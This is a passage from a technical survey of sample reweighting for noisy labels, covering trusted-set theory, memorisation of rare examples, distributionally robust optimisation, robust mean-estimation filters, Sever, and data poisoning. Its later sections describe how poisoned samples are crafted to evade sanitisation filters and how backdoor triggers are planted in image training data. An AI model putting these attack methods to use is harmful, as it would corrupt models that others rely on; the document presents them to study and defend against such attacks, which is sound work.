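Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that a trusted set can drive the weights of mislabelled samples to exactly 0, at least for a time. They analyse a two-class network with labels of +1 and −1 and the squared loss. Each weight persists from one step to the next, and the method cuts it off at 0 and 1. Let $u = f - y$ be the difference between the network's output and the label, and let $K$ be the similarity between the gradients of two samples' outputs. The update is approximately

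$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \beta\, u_i \sum_{j} K(x_i, x^v_j)\, u^v_j,$$

where $x^v_j$ and $u^v_j$ belong to the trusted samples and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the inner-product rule again, and the weights pass through three phases.

In the alignment phase, the network's outputs are still close to 0, so each $u$ is close to $-y$ and each term of the sum has the sign of $y_i\,y^v_j\,K$. If similarity is positive within a class and negative between classes, every term is positive for a correct label and negative for a wrong one. If all the similarities are also at least $\gamma$ in size, the weights reach 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones after about $1 + 1/(m\beta\gamma)$ steps, where $m$ is the number of trusted samples. More trusted samples or better-separated classes shorten this phase.

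In the filtering phase, the weights of mislabelled samples stay at 0, so the network trains only on correctly labelled ones. Its errors on the trusted set shrink as it learns. Its outputs for mislabelled samples move towards their true classes, so the difference between those outputs and the wrong labels grows from about 1 to about 2.

The signal that adjusts the weights to keep wrong labels out depends on the product of these two differences, so it weakens as the network gets better on the trusted set. At the start, the product is about $1\times1 = 1$ for each pair of samples. Once the error on the trusted samples has fallen to 0.01, it is $2\times0.01 = 0.02$, fifty times weaker, even though the wrong labels are now easier to detect.

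The late phase begins when the errors on the trusted samples are about as small as the approximation errors, which depend on the learning rate and the network's width. The theorem's guarantee then ends. Mislabelled samples can regain weight, but the theorem does not prove that they must. In an experiment with two MNIST digits, their weights drifted slightly and slowly away from 0.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, which applies only when the weights converge to positive limits. But if wrong labels regain weight late in training and keep it, the network can start to memorise them, and the original objection applies again.

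The similarity assumption is demanding because it requires every sample to resemble every trusted sample of its own class and none from the other. An unusual but honest payment or a blurred scan may not meet it. Zhang and colleagues show that the similarities can be shifted by a constant if the errors on the trusted set nearly balance out, and that subtracting an average can serve the same purpose at the first step. They checked these patterns on MNIST digits, which are much easier to separate than most real classes. Like the theorem they respond to, theirs requires a very wide network and a small learning rate.

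### A cheaper rule based on features

Zhang and colleagues also propose feature-based reweighting (FBR), which needs no trial step. It compares samples by their features in the network's second-to-last layer:

1. Subtract the average features of the trusted set from every sample's features.
2. Compute each training sample's similarity to every trusted sample, and average it by class.
3. Subtract the second-highest class average, so that only the most similar class keeps a positive average.
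4. Add up the similarities, counting trusted samples with the same label positively and the others negatively.
5. Raise the sample's weight if the total is positive and lower it if the total is negative, keeping it between 0 and 1.

The published update has the opposite sign in its last step, which would lower the weights of well-matched samples and looks like a slip.

The rule does not use the network's errors on the trusted set, so its signal need not fade as those errors shrink. It also identifies the class that a suspect sample most resembles. That class could serve as a pseudo-label, but FBR uses it only to set a weight.

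With the suggested default settings and the same number of trusted samples in each class, the subtraction in step 3 cancels out, so the total is proportional to the sample's average similarity to the trusted samples that share its label. A truck labelled "automobile" could pass this test, because trucks resemble automobiles more than they resemble most other classes. The paper also suggests changing the settings during training, which can make the test stricter.

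The table shows test accuracy (%) for FBR, plain training, Meta-Weight-Net and FINE, which selects clean samples without a trusted set. FBR had 2,000 trusted images. "Systematic" errors switch labels between particular classes.

| Dataset (errors) | Plain | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | FINE | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20% random) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
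| CIFAR-10 (50% random) | 78.2 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (40% systematic) | 85.0 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (20% random) | 58.7 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (50% random) | 42.5 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (40% systematic) | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

FBR has the best result in five of the six rows. A version that uses gradient similarity instead of features scored within one point of FBR in every row, so using features reduces computation with little loss of accuracy. FBR's largest gain is on systematic errors in CIFAR-100, where labels move between related classes. DivideMix, which relies on the loss, scored only 52.3% with these errors. A trusted set can reveal them because its labels don't follow the same pattern.

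FBR does not beat the best relabelling methods on human errors. It scored 74.2% on Clothing1M and 85.6% on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. DivideMix scored higher on both without any trusted images, although the training setups differ.

### When to stop training or freeze the weights

Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy fell by 4.5 to 11.7 points from its best epoch to its last. On CIFAR-10, its last-epoch accuracy was lower than that of plain training with each kind of error. Ren and colleagues found early stopping unnecessary in their own experiments, but these results show that learned weights don't always remove the need for it. The best-epoch figures are also optimistic if the epoch was chosen by test accuracy.

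The three-phase theorem suggests monitoring the loss on the trusted set. While this loss is falling, the trusted samples provide useful information for setting the sample weights. Once it levels off near zero, further updates may mostly reflect approximation error, so it makes sense to freeze the weights. This is a more direct check than IAD's stopping rule, which depends only on whether the ranking of samples has settled. Zhang and colleagues did not test freezing, so it is an inference from their theorem.

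The method of Ren and colleagues assumes that the network also trains on the trusted samples. The network can then memorise them, which makes their loss a poor guide because it falls towards zero even if the network still does badly on new data. Keeping the trusted samples out of ordinary training should keep their loss informative for longer. They still influence the sample weights, though, so a second clean set is safer for deciding when to stop training.

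If suspect samples have a weight of exactly 0 when the weights are frozen, the network can keep learning from the other samples without fitting the suspects' labels. If their weights are small but positive, the network will gradually fit those labels too, so training should stop soon after the freeze. However, with weights frozen at 0, any clean sample mistakenly treated as suspect stays excluded for the rest of training.

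## Good examples that look like outliers and bad ones that do not

The clean samples that a weighting method excludes by mistake are rarely a random selection. Most scores measure how unusual a sample is to the model, so a rare or difficult good sample can get a low weight (a false alarm), and a corrupted but unremarkable sample can keep a high one (a miss). Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

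### A small group over two rounds

Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 honest payments, 950 domestic and 50 made abroad. Early in training, the average loss is 0.4 for domestic payments and 2.0 for foreign ones, because the model has seen so few of them. In each round the bank multiplies each payment's weight by $e^{-l}$, where $l$ is its loss, then rescales the weights so that domestic payments have a weight of 1. This is the rule of Bar and colleagues with $\eta = 1$. Assume that the groups do not influence each other, and that a round of training at weight $w$ multiplies a group's loss by $2^{-w}$, so a weight of 1 halves it.

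| | Domestic | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Weight in round 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Loss after round 1 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Weight in round 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Loss after round 2 | 0.10 | 1.69 |
| Loss after two rounds with equal weights | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The foreign payments' share of the total weight falls from 5% to about 1% and then to 0.2%. The model would have learned them at nearly the same pace as the others if their weights had not been reduced. The bank might not notice, because the weighted training loss after two rounds is 0.10, lower than the 0.12 that equal weights would give. Fifty mislabelled payments with the same losses would have had the same weights.

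The result depends heavily on how fast the weights change. With $\eta = 0.1$, the foreign payments' loss would be 0.65 after two rounds, close to the 0.50 under equal weights. But changing the weights slowly also gives the model more time to learn wrong labels.

Majidi, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond*, use the same rule and point out that it cannot restore an example whose early losses were high. They therefore raise every weight to a power slightly below 1 after each update, which pulls the weights towards equality, and phase the weighting in over the first 20 epochs. In their test on clothing images, some hard but clean examples lost weight early and recovered later. But recovery can be slow. With their power of 0.98, a weight of 0.04 would take about 75 epochs to return to 0.5, even if the two groups'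 losses had become equal.

### Why rare examples have to be fitted

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that unusual examples matter a great deal for predicting other examples when the data has a long tail, meaning that many rare kinds of example together make up a large part of it. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles, and assumes that a model cannot predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

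Take a subpopulation that appears exactly once among $n$ training samples. If it makes up about $1/n$ of all data, fitting that one example improves predictions on about $1/n$ of future cases. If it is far rarer, fitting the example gains almost nothing. A single example cannot show which of these is true, so the best a learner can do is to use the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once:

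$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to its chance of appearing exactly once. Feldman proves that each example that appears alone from its subpopulation, if the model fails to fit it, adds at least $\tau_1$ to the model's expected error relative to the best possible learner.

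In one of his examples, half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency $1/n$ and the other half from subpopulations with frequency $1/n^2$. Only about 27% of the examples that appear once then come from the more common subpopulations. A learner that could identify the other 73% could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. A learner that can't tell them apart and ignores every example that appears once has to guess on 18% of future data, in addition to the data from subpopulations that never appeared in training, where any learner has to guess.

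For a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. A ten-class model that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

The argument extends to labels that may be wrong. Not fitting an example that appears once then raises the expected error by $\tau_1$ times a margin, which is the probability that the example's label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If the label is 60% likely to be right and the next most likely label has a probability of 30%, the margin is 0.3 and the label is still worth fitting. So when nothing else in the dataset resembles an example, doubt about its label is not enough reason to ignore it.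 In a common subpopulation, a model can infer the correct label from the other examples, and fitting a wrong one can do harm.

Later theory has strengthened the case for memorising rare examples. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) covers subpopulations so rare that a learner could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy, but the learner cannot tell which ones they are. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove for a linear model that memorising rare features can also help with test examples that combine those features in ways not seen in the training data.

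### What happens when rare examples are removed

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image.

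Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. A large drop there is unsurprising, since Feldman and Zhang had picked those images because they depended on the removed ones, but the overall loss of 2.5 points is a fair measure of the removal's effect. Some of the pairs are near-duplicates, which exaggerates the value of memorising, but most show different objects that look alike.

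Feldman and Zhang looked at the images that networks had to memorise and found atypical examples mixed with ambiguous and mislabelled ones. A filter would struggle to keep the atypical examples while removing the mislabelled ones.

Other experiments limit memorisation during training instead of removing samples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) penalised memorisation on ImageNet-LT, a photograph collection in which some classes have very few training images. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy on larger classes only sometimes rose. A sample can also be rare within a common class. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) counts an oddly written 3 as part of the long tail, although 3s are common. Differentially private training, which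 limits the influence of any one sample on the model, reduces performance most on such samples. Giving small classes extra weight would not protect these samples.

### The opposite response to a high loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) raises the weight of high-loss samples to protect weak groups. It trains a model for the worst case among a set of distributions close to the training data. One common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the samples, giving those samples a weight of $1/\alpha$ and all others 0. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples, this average is at least as high as any group's average loss, so lowering it limits the loss of every group. The method does not need group labels.

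With $\alpha = 5\%$, the 50 foreign payments in the bank example would each start with a weight of 20 and the domestic ones with 0. If 20 of the domestic payments are mislabelled and each has a loss of 4, the worst 5% consists of these 20 and 30 of the foreign payments. The mislabelled payments make up 2% of the data but get 40% of the weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that DRO was less accurate than ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and that its accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. After they removed the 1,000 records with the highest losses, out of 5,049, DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hardly affected ordinary training but made DRO much worse and unstable again.

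### Attempts to do both

DORO drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the bank example, dropping the top 2% removes the mislabelled payments, and all the weight goes to the foreign ones. This works only because the mislabelled payments have the highest losses. If both groups had a loss of 2, dropping 20 of the 70 at random would leave about 14 mislabelled payments, which would get 29% of the weight.

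The theory behind DORO assumes that $\epsilon$ is at least the true contamination ratio and that the loss on clean data is not too heavy-tailed. If the loss has a bounded second moment, the model's CVaR on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. No method can improve on that rate in general. The guarantee applies to the exact minimum of the objective, which is hard to find for a neural network.

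The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The margins of error on the two larger datasets are 2 to 4 points. Protecting the weakest group can also lower average accuracy, which CVaR reduced from 95.0% to 82.8% on CelebA. These results also depend on group labels, which DRO is supposed to do without. Zhai and colleagues used the group labels of a validation set to choose which model to keep, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

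The amount dropped, $\epsilon$, has to be chosen carefully. On CelebA, with $\alpha$ fixed at 20%, accuracy on the worst group was highest at $\epsilon = 0.5\%$ and fell as $\epsilon$ increased. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so dropping much more than that could remove the whole group. This result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' advice for anomaly detection, based on overall AUC, to reject more samples than are contaminated.

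In *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a similar loss that excludes both the examples with the highest losses, as likely outliers, and those with the lowest, as likely members of the majority. Using it requires knowing the proportion of outliers.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the idea to models that predict how long patients will survive. The standard loss for these models compares patients with one another, so they can't simply sort individual losses and drop the largest. Instead, they alternate between adjusting two sets of weights, one that limits the influence of likely outliers and one that concentrates on the remaining patients who are hardest to predict.

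In a simulation, 90% of the training data came from a majority group, 8% from a minority and 2% from outliers. The score was how often a model ranked two patients' risks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. In the worse-served group, a standard model scored about 0.55 and the new method close to 0.70. Without the protection against outliers, the new method's results fluctuated widely. Both risk factors affected the simulated outliers in the opposite direction from the majority, which should make the outliers fairly easy to recognise by their loss.

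Results were mixed on real patient data with some survival times artificially altered. On a breast-cancer dataset, the score for the worst-served group rose from 0.501 with a standard linear model to 0.613, and the overall score rose too. On a second dataset, the worst-served group's score rose only from 0.618 to 0.631, well within the variation between runs, and the predicted survival probabilities became less accurate. Unlike the DORO experiments, these experiments did not use group labels to choose the model.

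A theoretical approach from 2025 avoids the conflict by treating contamination and changes in the data as separate problems. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that CVaR favours extreme samples, and that nobody has shown that the DORO algorithm finds a near-optimal solution. In their setting, an adversary may replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data after inspecting it, and future inputs may then move a limited average distance from the clean distribution. For the models they cover, protection against this movement is equivalent to a penalty on large parameters:

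$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[l(\theta;x,y)\right] + \rho\,\zeta\,\lVert\theta\rVert,$$

where $\rho$ is the allowed distance and $\zeta$ is the steepest slope of the loss. No step raises the weight of high-loss samples. The algorithm protects itself against contamination by using a robust estimate of the mean in its updates, and its error is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

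This is an efficient algorithm with a proof, but it covers only linear predictors with convex, bounded-slope losses and inputs with bounded covariance. It also protects against a different danger, since a penalty on large parameters does not specifically help a group that makes up 5% of the data and behaves differently from the rest.

### Corruption that the loss does not register

Bad examples that a defence misses are harder to study because they do not stand out. Majidi and colleagues produced a clear case by blurring 40% of the training images in Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.1%, yet the blurred images had about the same average loss as the sharp ones throughout training. A blurred shirt still looks like a shirt and has the right label, so the network fits it easily. Loss-based weighting could not have identified these images.

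They therefore replaced the loss in the weighting rule with a measure of sharpness. The Laplacian, a standard image filter, responds strongly to sharp edges, so its output varies little across a blurred image. Weights based on this variation raised accuracy to 90.1%, which recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The measure does not depend on the network, so it has to be computed only once per image, but someone has to know that blur is the problem.

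The ImageNet experiments weighted training images using a separate network that rates image quality. With blurred training images, accuracy was 71.0% for plain training, 70.8% for a competing method that relies on the training loss, and 71.2% with the quality-based weights. The three methods ranked in the same order with heavily compressed images. These differences are small, partly because the corruption had lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

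Reconstruction error can miss blur too. Majidi and colleagues tested principal component analysis, which compresses and rebuilds data much as a simple autoencoder does, on photographs of faces. When they added random pixel noise to the training images, weights based on reconstruction error lowered the error on clean test images from 37.5 to 25.9. When they blurred the training images instead, the error only fell from 19.0 to 18.9. Blurred images have less fine detail to rebuild, so they don't get a high reconstruction error.

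Wrong labels can also escape notice even when no attacker has designed the samples to look ordinary. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) plotted the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images during training. The two distributions overlapped, whether the errors depended only on the class or on the image.

A network's features may also hide such samples. Feldman and Zhang took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on subsets of the data. By this test, only 38 training images were substantially memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The features had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label. A score that compares features from a fully trained network could therefore fail to flag a mislabelled image.

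### Whether relabelling copes better

Relabelling does not help with wrong labels that escape detection, because a method only relabels the samples it suspects. Even if it did relabel them, the pseudo-label would add little, because it would nearly always repeat the wrong label, as Fan and Li found with human errors. Relabelling would not help with the blurred images even if the detector were perfect, because their labels were already right. Giving those images a lower weight is the better response.

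A false alarm usually does more harm with relabelling than with down-weighting. The reason follows from Feldman and Zhang's definition of memorisation, which is the probability that a network predicts an image's given label after training on the image, minus the probability that it does so without training on it. If the difference is 0.9, networks that have not seen the image predict its given label at most 10% of the time, so a pseudo-label from such a network would replace that label at least 90% of the time. The new label may be right if the image was mislabelled, but if the image is a rare, correctly labelled example, the new label is wrong and turns the only evidence about its subpopulation into evidence for another class.

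Correction works best where there are many similar examples. Liu compares memorising noisy labels with two methods that adjust the loss to undo label errors. Both methods very probably improve predictions for inputs that appear often, but have a substantial chance of doing worse than memorisation for rare ones. For example, suppose that there are two classes, 30% of labels are wrong, and a method moves its prediction towards the majority label among similar examples. The majority is wrong 22% of the time with three examples and 8% with eleven. When two of three labels are wrong, a model that adopts the majority label is always wrong, while one that memorises the labels is still right a third of the time.

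Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found a similar pattern in semi-supervised learning, which DivideMix applies to its suspect samples. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 250 correct labels and pseudo-labels for the rest. Accuracy rose steadily for automobiles, which the network already recognised well, but stayed low for dogs. When they used 185 labels, with fewer for dogs than for automobiles, accuracy on dogs fell as training on pseudo-labels continued. A group that the network recognises poorly gets poor pseudo-labels, so it suffers most from confirmation bias. The remedies they discuss include collecting more real labels. For a rare group, that means having people check the samples that a score would flag.

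## Deliberately poisoned data

An adversary can plant samples that each look ordinary but together change the model. Weights or pseudo-labels based on how unusual a single sample looks offer little protection against these samples.

Suppose, for example, that we estimate a mean from samples with 10,000 coordinates, and that the coordinates of each honest sample are independent standard Gaussians. An honest sample's distance from the true mean is then close to $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, and more than 99% of honest samples lie at a distance between 98 and 102. An adversary replaces 1% of the samples with points at a distance of 100, all in the same direction. A test based on distance from the true mean can't separate these points from the honest samples, but together they move the estimated mean by $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. With a million honest samples, chance alone would move it by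 only about 0.1.

Distance-based weights can even favour the planted points. If the adversary places them at a distance of 98, they are closer to the centre than nearly all honest samples. IAD's formula would then give each a weight above 0.9, while half of the honest samples get less than 0.5. Familiar robust estimates do not solve the problem either. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that the median of each coordinate can leave an error proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the planted fraction. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all samples, can do equally badly.

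### Finding the shared direction

The planted points are easy to find once we know which direction to look in. Along that direction, clean samples have a variance of 1 and rarely lie more than 3 from the mean, while the planted points lie at 100 and raise the variance to about 100.

If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points are shifted a distance $s$ in one direction, they move the mean by $\epsilon s$ and add about $\epsilon s^2$ to the variance in that direction. Moving the mean by $\delta$ therefore adds about $\delta^2/\epsilon$ to the variance. An adversary who must keep the added variance below 1 can move the mean by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is 0.1 for $\epsilon = 1\%$, regardless of the number of dimensions. Planted points shifted in random directions may be impossible to detect, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that their effects on the mean mostly cancel out, so a defence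 does not need to find them.

The filtering algorithm uses this connection between the mean and the variance:

1. Give every sample the same weight $w_i$.
2. Compute the weighted mean $\mu$ and the weighted covariance matrix.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the weighted variance is largest (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix).
4. If the variance in that direction is below a set bound, stop and return $\mu$.
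5. Otherwise, compute each sample's squared projection $t_i = \big(v\cdot(x_i-\mu)\big)^2$, update the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\left(1-\frac{t_i}{t_{\max}}\right),$$

   where $t_{\max}$ is the largest $t_i$ among samples that still have weight, and go back to step 2.

This update appears in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020), and *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) uses it to fit regression models. In the example, the contaminated mean lies 1 unit along $v$, so each planted point has $t_i = 99^2 = 9{,}801$. This is also $t_{\max}$, so all the planted points drop to weight 0 in one round. An honest sample has a $t_i$ of about 2 on average, so it loses about 0.02% of its weight. If an adversary spread the points over several directions and distances, the algorithm would need more rounds.

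Honest samples lose little weight even over many rounds. In each round, a sample loses $w_i t_i/t_{\max}$, which is proportional to its contribution to the variance. As long as the planted samples contribute at least half of the variance, they lose at least as much weight in total as the honest ones. The planted samples start with only a share $\epsilon$ of the weight, so the honest samples cannot lose more than $\epsilon$. The planted samples contribute at least half of the variance if the bound in step 4 is somewhat more than twice the variance that honest data can produce.

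In *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020) show that a version of the filter with smaller steps and a cap on each weight is an instance of multiplicative weights. Bar and colleagues apply the same rule to each sample's own loss, whereas the filter lowers weights along a direction that can be found only from all the samples together.

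### What the filter guarantees

Hopkins and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated mean is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whatever the dimension, under these assumptions:

- The honest data has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
- The adversary replaces at most 10% of the samples (a variant of the algorithm works for any fraction below half).
- The number of samples is at least of order $d\log d/\epsilon$, which is about 9 million in the example, before any constant factor.

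The bound holds even against the strongest adversary from the first section, so under these assumptions weights can withstand an informed attack.

Without stronger assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, an example from Bahng and Zhang amounts to a dataset in which 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 10. The true mean is 0.1 if the 10s are rare but genuine, and 0 if an adversary planted them among data that is always 0. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. This is the problem of rare examples again, and more data does not solve it. If the genuine data is known to be Gaussian, the unavoidable error is smaller, of order $\epsilon$.

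A genuine minority can also break the assumption about variance. Suppose that 5% of a bank's payments come from abroad and all differ from domestic ones by 20 standard deviations in the same direction. They add about 19 to the variance in that direction, so a filter that expects a variance of 1 would flag them as an attack. The bank could raise the bound to 20, but an adversary could then move the mean about 4.5 times as far ($\sqrt{20}$).

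The same guarantee holds, with a small change, if the algorithm removes samples instead of lowering their weights. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that removes each sample with probability $t_i/t_{\max}$. On average, it removes at least as many planted samples as honest ones, but a particular run can do worse. The weighted version takes at least as much weight from planted samples as from honest ones in every round. Removal is usually faster in practice, because each round tends to remove several samples, while the weighted version may bring only one weight to 0 per round. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a filter that removes samples may reject many good ones, but with high probability the total it rejects is of order $\epsilon$. The score matters much more here than whether the algorithm uses it to weight or remove samples.

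Even if most of the data is bad, an algorithm can return a short list of candidates that includes one close to the true mean. Bahng and Zhang note that a single sample known to be clean is then enough to pick the right candidate, though that sample alone would be far too noisy to estimate the mean.

### Attacks designed to pass a filter

Planted samples can also get past ordinary filters in classification. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove suspicious samples before training a linear classifier. The filters flagged samples that were far from the centre of their class, far from that centre along the line between the two class centres, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main directions of variation, or high in loss.

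Koh and colleagues designed attacks that took these filters into account. Planted samples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam classifier trained on emails from the company Enron from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed against them, so a defence tested only against such attacks may be much weaker than it seems.

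These attacks exploit how the filters judge samples. A few planted samples close together make one another look normal in a nearest-neighbour test. Planted samples can also have a low loss, because the model learns to fit them and fits clean samples less well. A weight based on either score would fail in the same way, since samples that look normal keep nearly all their weight.

Stronger regularisation did not help in general, and test error in attacks against the distance filter generally rose. Regularisation limits the influence of any single sample, but it also makes it harder for the model to fit both the planted and honest samples. It helped sample weights keep their effect during long training, as described earlier, but that benefit depends on the right samples having low weights, which an adversary can prevent.

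The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data, the filter and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm than the attacker expected, the loss-based filter became much more effective, but the other filters did not. Some datasets are also harder to attack. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that proved simple distance filters were enough to protect linear models on two image datasets.

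Part of the damage comes from standard loss functions, which have no upper limit, so a few samples can outweigh many others. If a trainer could directly minimise the number of misclassified samples instead, an adversary with 3% of the data could add only about 3 percentage points ($\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$) to the error on the clean training samples. A bounded loss such as absolute error could reduce a few samples' influence, but Koh and colleagues warn that bounded losses are harder to minimise and that an attacker could try to steer training towards a bad solution.

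### Filtering gradients

*Sever* applies the filtering algorithm to model training. Each training step follows the average gradient, so protecting it is a problem of estimating a mean. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use the following procedure:

1. Train the base model on all the remaining samples.
2. Compute each sample's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
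3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove some of the samples with the highest scores, and return to step 1 until there is no more excess variance.

Planted samples can change the model much only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, a pattern that *Sever*'s score detects. *Sever* needs no trusted samples, unlike the method of Ren and colleagues, which compares gradients with those of a trusted set.

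The guarantee is similar to the one for means. It requires the gradients of clean samples to have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, for all parameter values. With probability at least 90%, *Sever* then stops at parameters where the average gradient on clean data is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus any error left by the base training. This gradient would be 0 at an exact minimum. If the loss is convex, as for linear models with standard losses, the model's clean loss is also close to the lowest possible. For a neural network, a small gradient does not guarantee a good model.

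Diakonikolas and colleagues tested *Sever* on the Enron emails against attacks by Koh and colleagues. With 1% planted samples, the highest error across 96 versions of the attack was 7.3% with *Sever* and 13.4% to 20.5% with the other defences, compared with 3% without an attack. They also tested *Sever* on predicting how strongly molecules act on a protein. With 10% planted samples, the mean squared error was 1.42 with *Sever* and 1.51 to 2.33 with other methods, compared with 1.23 on the original data. Most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter in this test, because they removed mostly genuine samples and so increased the planted samples' share.

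*Sever* can need several rounds of filtering to expose an attack. With 3% planted emails and two rounds, six of 48 attacks caused much higher errors than the rest, up to 13.5%. Some planted emails had a gradient of exactly 0 at first because the model already classified them correctly, so no gradient score could detect them. Once the filter removed other planted emails, the model began to misclassify these, and their scores rose. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

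The experiments do not fully match the theorem, which needs random removal and a stopping rule based on the variance. They removed a fixed share of samples for a fixed number of rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the attack settings that hurt *Sever* most, but the attacks they used on the emails came from work on other filters. Koh and colleagues recommended designing an attack against *Sever* specifically. The bound on the variance may also fail on real data, which often varies a great deal in a few directions.

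For neural networks, a related defence called spectral signatures looks for a shared direction in the features of a late layer. Bahng and Zhang explain that it fails if the poisoned samples distort these features, because clean and poisoned samples may then no longer differ in any direction. Defending against such attacks is still an open problem.

### Backdoors

The attacks described so far raise the error on ordinary data. A backdoor attack instead trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose.

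A backdoor needs few poisoned samples, and it does not show up in ordinary test accuracy. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 150 of 50,000, and changed their labels to the target class. The trained model's accuracy on normal images was 93%, the same as without the attack, but it classified 99% of test images with the trigger as the target class (the attack success rate).

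A simple trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a truck or a cat, so poisoned samples often have an unusually low loss early in training, the opposite of what the small-loss hypothesis predicts. If the average loss over ten epochs were 0.05 for poisoned images and 0.5 for clean ones, the rule of Bar and colleagues with $\eta = 0.1$ would give each poisoned image about 1.6 times the weight of a clean one ($e^{0.45}$).

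Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this reversal. The version that Guo and colleagues tested trains for ten epochs and sets aside the 5% of samples with the lowest loss as suspects. It then trains on the other 95% for 180 epochs and spends the last ten raising the loss on the suspects. This last phase, called unlearning, is the same as giving the suspects a negative weight.

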